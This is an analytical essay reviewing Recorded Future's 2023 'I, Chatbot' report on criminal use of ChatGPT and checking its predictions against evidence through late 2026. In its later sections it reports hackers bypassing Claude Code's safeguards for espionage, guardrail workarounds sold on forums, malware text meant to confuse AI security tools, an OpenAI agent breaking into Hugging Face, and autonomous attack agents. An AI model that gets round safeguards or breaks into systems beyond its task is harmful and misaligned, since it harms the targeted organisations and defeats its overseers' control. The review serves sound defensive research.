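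Other companies kept making the claim. In April 2023, Cybersixgill presented it as a main finding of its annual report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report finds generative AI is lowering the barrier of entry to cybercrime* (2023). Cybersixgill's report analysed material from 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. Kaspersky repeated the claim in 2024, while predicting that generative AI was unlikely to revolutionise attacks that year. All these companies could have got the idea from Check Point, from each other or from trying the chatbot themselves.

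Recorded Future mostly contributed a wider range of evidence. Four of the five malware cases it added came from XSS and Exploit. It also covered money-making schemes in more detail and tried to reproduce some of what forum members were sharing. Its most useful addition may have been its warning that most of the talk was speculation and that people were selling worthless "ChatGPT malware" to beginners. Check Point's January post called the tools basic but did not mention either problem.

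### Recorded Future's commercial interest

Recorded Future sells the kind of monitoring that produced the 1,582 references. Webz.io had a similar commercial interest and ended its article by saying that monitoring such discussions is critical for threat-intelligence companies.

Recorded Future had a second interest in the subject. On 11 April 2023, less than 11 weeks after publishing *I, Chatbot*, it launched a product built on OpenAI's GPT. Recorded Future (2023) said it had trained the model on more than 40,000 notes by Insikt Group's analysts, along with the company's other data. The product would automatically assess threats to customers and help make up for a shortage of skilled staff. The sales pitch resembled the report's warning about criminals, since both said GPT would let people with less expertise do more.

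*I, Chatbot* does not mention a planned product, and the launch announcement does not give a date for when work on it began. The analysts may not have known about the product. How it would have influenced them is also unclear, because a company selling a GPT product benefits if people think the technology is powerful, but not if they think it is too dangerous to use.

These interests are a good reason to check the report's claims, but they don't show that the analysts distorted anything. Other security companies with similar incentives reached less alarming conclusions. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* concluded that AI was not disrupting the criminal underground as it had the IT industry. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* found less discussion on four forums than its researchers saw on LinkedIn, but acknowledged that criminals might be talking more elsewhere.

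Recorded Future's caveats also count in its favour, since a company concerned only with sales would have had little reason to print so many. The report's presentation is easier to criticise. The first key finding on page 1 is the claim, made without qualification, that ChatGPT lowers the barrier to entry. The caveats that the malware was buggy and that the activity was less serious than ransomware are also on page 1, but the remark about speculation is on page 10 and the warning about scams is on page 17.

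## Did the report's predictions hold?

*I, Chatbot* made four predictions that later evidence can test: that unskilled criminals would gain most from ChatGPT, that criminals would be a more immediate threat than governments, that AI would help with phishing, fraud and disinformation, and that better models would lead to more advanced malware. The prediction about fraud has held up best. Evidence gathered up to July 2026 was mostly against the prediction about unskilled criminals. Advanced malware was slow to arrive, but in the autumn of 2026 attackers began using largely autonomous AI tools, which made several earlier judgements outdated, including some of Recorded Future's own.

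### Did unskilled criminals gain most?

The fullest test is the Cambridge-led study of cybercrime forums by Hughes and colleagues. From a sample of 97,895 threads running to December 2025, they read 3,203 closely and sorted those by theme. They chose 300 at random across dates and forums and another 300 across topics. The other 2,603 were the threads on coding and hacking that they had identified with a language model. Including these threads should have made it easier to find beginners succeeding with AI, if they were posting about it.

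The researchers concluded that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier to cybercrime, and that beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Forum members said this was because someone who doesn't know roughly how code works can't tell which part has broken, or ask the chatbot to fix it. People who could already program benefited more, mainly by asking a chatbot about things they would otherwise have looked up.

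Forum users took an interest in "Dark AI", chatbots sold as having no guardrails, but the researchers saw no significant evidence of beginners using them to learn or to make working tools. In 2024, people who said they had developed one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

After late 2024, members complained that ways round the guardrails on mainstream models were hard to find and usually worked for a week at most. They could avoid this problem by running models on their own computers, but found those models slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues concluded that guardrails added enough cost and trouble to hinder crime at scale, though they would not stop a determined attacker.

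The money-making schemes in *I, Chatbot* lasted longer than the malware. Forum members were still sharing instructions for selling ChatGPT-written e-books in 2024. But such schemes took a lot of copying, pasting and editing, and often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, far less than the early posters had claimed.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026, reading another 575 threads. From January, forum members widely adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming, as legitimate companies were doing. They mostly used it to write general code that an illegal business happens to need. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many people who finished a project with AI couldn't make money from the project.

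The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups and criminals who talk only in private. Its conclusions also depend heavily on how the researchers interpreted the posts. They argue that if AI had greatly helped beginners, guides and paid services would have appeared on the forums. That's reasonable, but a beginner whose chatbot answers every question has less reason to post on a forum, so the study might have missed the beginners who succeeded.

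A few cases fit Recorded Future's prediction. *AI Hacking Incidents*, an online database of published reports, has entries from early 2025 for a novice malware builder and for ransomware made without coding. Both are graded as confirmed, but the grade refers to the use of AI, not the attacker's lack of skill. Two more entries, graded only as suspected, concern teenagers who allegedly used AI in attacks on Japanese companies. These cases suggest that AI helped some beginners, but they don't show how many.

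Recorded Future was still making the claim three years after *I, Chatbot*. Its *2026 State of Security*, published on 12 February 2026, said that AI "meaningfully expands what lower-skilled threat actors can achieve", but gave no measurement of the effect. The same report contains evidence that beginners had other help. The company counted 289 new ransomware variants in 2025, a third more than the year before, and most came from leaked source code and ready-made builders. Criminals could also rent infostealer kits.

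### Were criminals a more immediate threat than governments?

*AI Hacking Incidents* lists only five attacks from 2023. All five involved faked voices or faces, and none appears to be the work of a government. This fits Recorded Future's ranking, but none of the five resembles the ChatGPT malware discussed in much of its report.

State-linked groups soon appeared in the database. It lists five using ChatGPT in February 2024 alone, and about ten of its 27 cases for that year involve groups linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. That share probably overstates their role, because AI companies can see some of what happens on their own systems, and a report about state-backed spies is more newsworthy than one about fraudsters using AI to correct their spelling.

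The most prominent AI-assisted attack of 2025 was also state-linked. Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, its programming agent, and used it for many stages of an espionage campaign. An agent is a model connected to tools so it can carry out a series of steps by itself. Anthropic disrupted the campaign and described it as the first reported case of cyber-espionage orchestrated by AI.

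Other researchers disputed how much this meant. According to Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, a review of cases up to late 2025, critics pointed out that people still had to step in for about 10% of the work, at some of the decision points. Hughes and colleagues noted that Claude coordinated common open-source tools rather than inventing new methods, and cited a rebuttal that suggested a high failure rate. Even so, an attack in which people do only a tenth of the work is very different from copying code from a chatbot, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the AI's work succeeded.

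Criminals had plenty of success in 2025 with simpler methods. Recorded Future described English-speaking groups who phoned company help desks, posed as staff and had passwords reset. It thought they had probably used this method against the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op. Criminals probably were the more immediate threat for most companies, as *I, Chatbot* had predicted, but much of the danger came from methods that didn't need AI.

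### Did phishing, fraud and disinformation grow?

There is better evidence that criminals adopted AI for phishing than that it made phishing more harmful. In February 2026 Recorded Future reported that criminals were still using language models to improve their phishing, and that services selling ready-made phishing campaigns had added AI. It did not estimate how many more people were deceived as a result. Hughes and colleagues considered AI-written phishing emails and conversations a much larger development than AI hacking. However, they acknowledged that the forums they studied offered little direct insight into fraud against companies and consumers, so this conclusion rests partly on other people's reports.

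Recorded Future reported that fraud using synthetic identity documents rose by 300% in the first quarter of 2025, and that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) had increased more than tenfold since the start of 2024. The first figure comes from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. The headline of Sumsub's announcement limits the rise to the United States, which Recorded Future did not mention. Neither figure comes with a starting number, so both types of fraud could still be a small part of all fraud.

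Recorded Future cites an estimate that cryptocurrency scams cost victims nearly $10 billion in 2024. Large criminal operations in Cambodia and Myanmar ran many of these scams, using AI to help workers they had forced to take part. Nobody has worked out how much of the $10 billion would have been lost without AI.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In November 2026, CERT-In, India's computer emergency agency, warned that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

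*I, Chatbot* was therefore right to expect AI to help fraudsters, but it tested only written text, and much of the later evidence concerns faked faces, voices and documents. AI also hasn't helped every fraudster. Hughes and colleagues found romance scammers complaining that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead, and that potential victims had become more suspicious.

Recorded Future also overestimated how quickly impersonation would change corporate hacking. It had predicted that AI would very likely contribute to a major breach in 2025, either through convincing impersonation or through companies' own use of AI. It also expected that online business software would probably be involved. In February 2026 it judged that attacks using AI and attacks on such software had not yet meaningfully merged. It suggested that one reason was that the software was still easy enough to exploit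 without AI.

The prediction about disinformation has the least support of the three. The *2026 State of Security* reports as its key finding on influence operations that propagandists amplified hackers' claims during wars, and that finding doesn't mention AI. On the forums, Hughes and colleagues found people mass-producing articles to attract search traffic and advertising money. Some were also trying to get chatbots to recommend their brands. This fills the web with unreliable text, but the people producing it wanted clicks and customers more than political influence. Criminals may well have sold AI-written propaganda elsewhere, but there is little measured evidence that they did so on a large scale.

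### Did more advanced malware follow?

Recorded Future has since developed a way to test this prediction. Its AI Malware Maturity Model (AIM3) has five levels, based mainly on how much an attack depends on AI.

| AIM3 level | What attackers do | An example given by Recorded Future |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Build prototypes and proofs of concept | PromptLock, ransomware made for an academic paper |
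| 2. Adopting | Use AI for familiar tasks, such as writing phishing emails or code | OSSTUN, a tool for controlling hacked computers, which a state-sponsored group developed using Google's Gemini |
| 3. Optimizing | Have AI generate commands or adapt code during an attack | Lamehug, an infostealer that asks an online model for commands |
| 4. Transforming | Have AI plan and carry out several steps, with people still involved | The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted |
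| 5. Scaling | Have AI run whole campaigns without human oversight | None |

Nearly everything in *I, Chatbot* would belong at Levels 1 and 2 of the scale Recorded Future used in *AI Malware*. That report placed ten of its eleven examples at Levels 1 to 3. The only example at Level 4 was Anthropic's case, which Recorded Future called highly contested.

AIM3 helps separate demonstrations from real attacks, but it doesn't measure harm. A phishing email at Level 2 could cost a company more than an elaborate attack that fails at Level 4. Some of the ratings are also debatable. FRUITSHELL was rated Level 2 because it contained text meant to confuse AI security tools, which is more a defence against AI than a use of it.

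Recorded Future used the review to criticise exaggerated claims. Four reports had announced a "first-ever" AI malware or attack between July and November 2025, and Recorded Future thought security companies were quick to make claims that nobody could independently verify. PromptLock was one of its examples. Yet in February 2026, Recorded Future's own *2026 State of Security* repeated the debunked claim, calling PromptLock "the first known AI-powered ransomware" and listing it under ransomware campaigns without mentioning that it came from an academic project.

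The February report was otherwise cautious. It said in its foreword that 2025 "was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations", and in a later chapter it called fully autonomous attacks "theoretical rather than operational". That was a fair summary of the public evidence at the time.

Signs of more serious work appeared in 2026. Check Point described VoidLink, malware that a single developer had built with AI. It was far more advanced than the scripts of 2023, but it is weak evidence about beginners, since its author was a developer. In May, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google believed AI had helped to develop the exploit. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google thought it might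 have prevented this. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account of forum members using AI to discover new flaws, which suggests that the forums were a poor guide to what the best attackers could do.

On 3 September, Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) judged that AI had mostly added to existing methods in the first half of the year. The AI malware it had seen was still at Levels 1 to 3. One example was PromptSpy, an Android program that uses Gemini to interpret the phone's screen so that it can stay installed on different phone models. For attacks on software flaws, the report expected AI to cut costs for "skilled operators", a different group from the novices in *I, Chatbot*.

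In July an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. As a caveat in its September report, Recorded Future accepted that the incident showed agents could find and exploit a flaw with little human help. The agent belonged to OpenAI and did not seem to be aiming at particular targets, so this was not a criminal attack, but it showed that the technology was ready for one.

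### The attacks of autumn 2026

Criminal attacks of this kind followed within months. By September, Google had seen a financially motivated attacker use a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours, CyberInsider reported. Google had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

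On 16 November Google announced what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from end to end. The system, which Google called exploit_agent, watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaws they fixed, then wrote and launched attacks (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or government. Stolen data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

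Based on Google's description, exploit_agent seems to be at or near Level 5 of AIM3. Nine months earlier, Recorded Future had called attacks at that level theoretical.

Governments soon reported attacks too. In late November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents, four of which had succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Two of the four hit critical infrastructure operators but caused no major disruption. The same week, Italy's national response team described agents breaking into many systems within a few hours, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

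Microsoft then linked CyberStrikeAI, a hacking tool built from AI agents, to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruder accessed subscriber records and planted malicious code on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

The overall count has risen too. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The share in which AI carried out some of the attack, instead of just assisting a person, rose from 13 of 80 to 79 of 177. The database counts what people published, and most of its entries rest on a single publisher, so growing interest in the subject could explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it, given what the three governments saw.

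John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that these attackers were mostly exploiting known flaws that nobody had fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale. The British agency also blamed old weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and missing login checks. *I, Chatbot* predicted that future models would be faster and better at complex tasks, which is roughly what happened.

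New agents that test and correct their own work could also help unskilled criminals. The main obstacle for beginners on the forums was that they couldn't repair broken code. Hughes and colleagues had imagined a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a package that would let one person automate much of what a criminal group does, but found only faint signs of it in data that ended in July. By late November, the Swiss agency said the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October.

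So far, though, nobody has shown that beginners carried out these attacks. The Swiss attackers remain unidentified, and Google warned that the technology could help criminals with little technical skill but didn't show that it already had. Many people were still getting poor results from AI. After PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, received fixes for two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.
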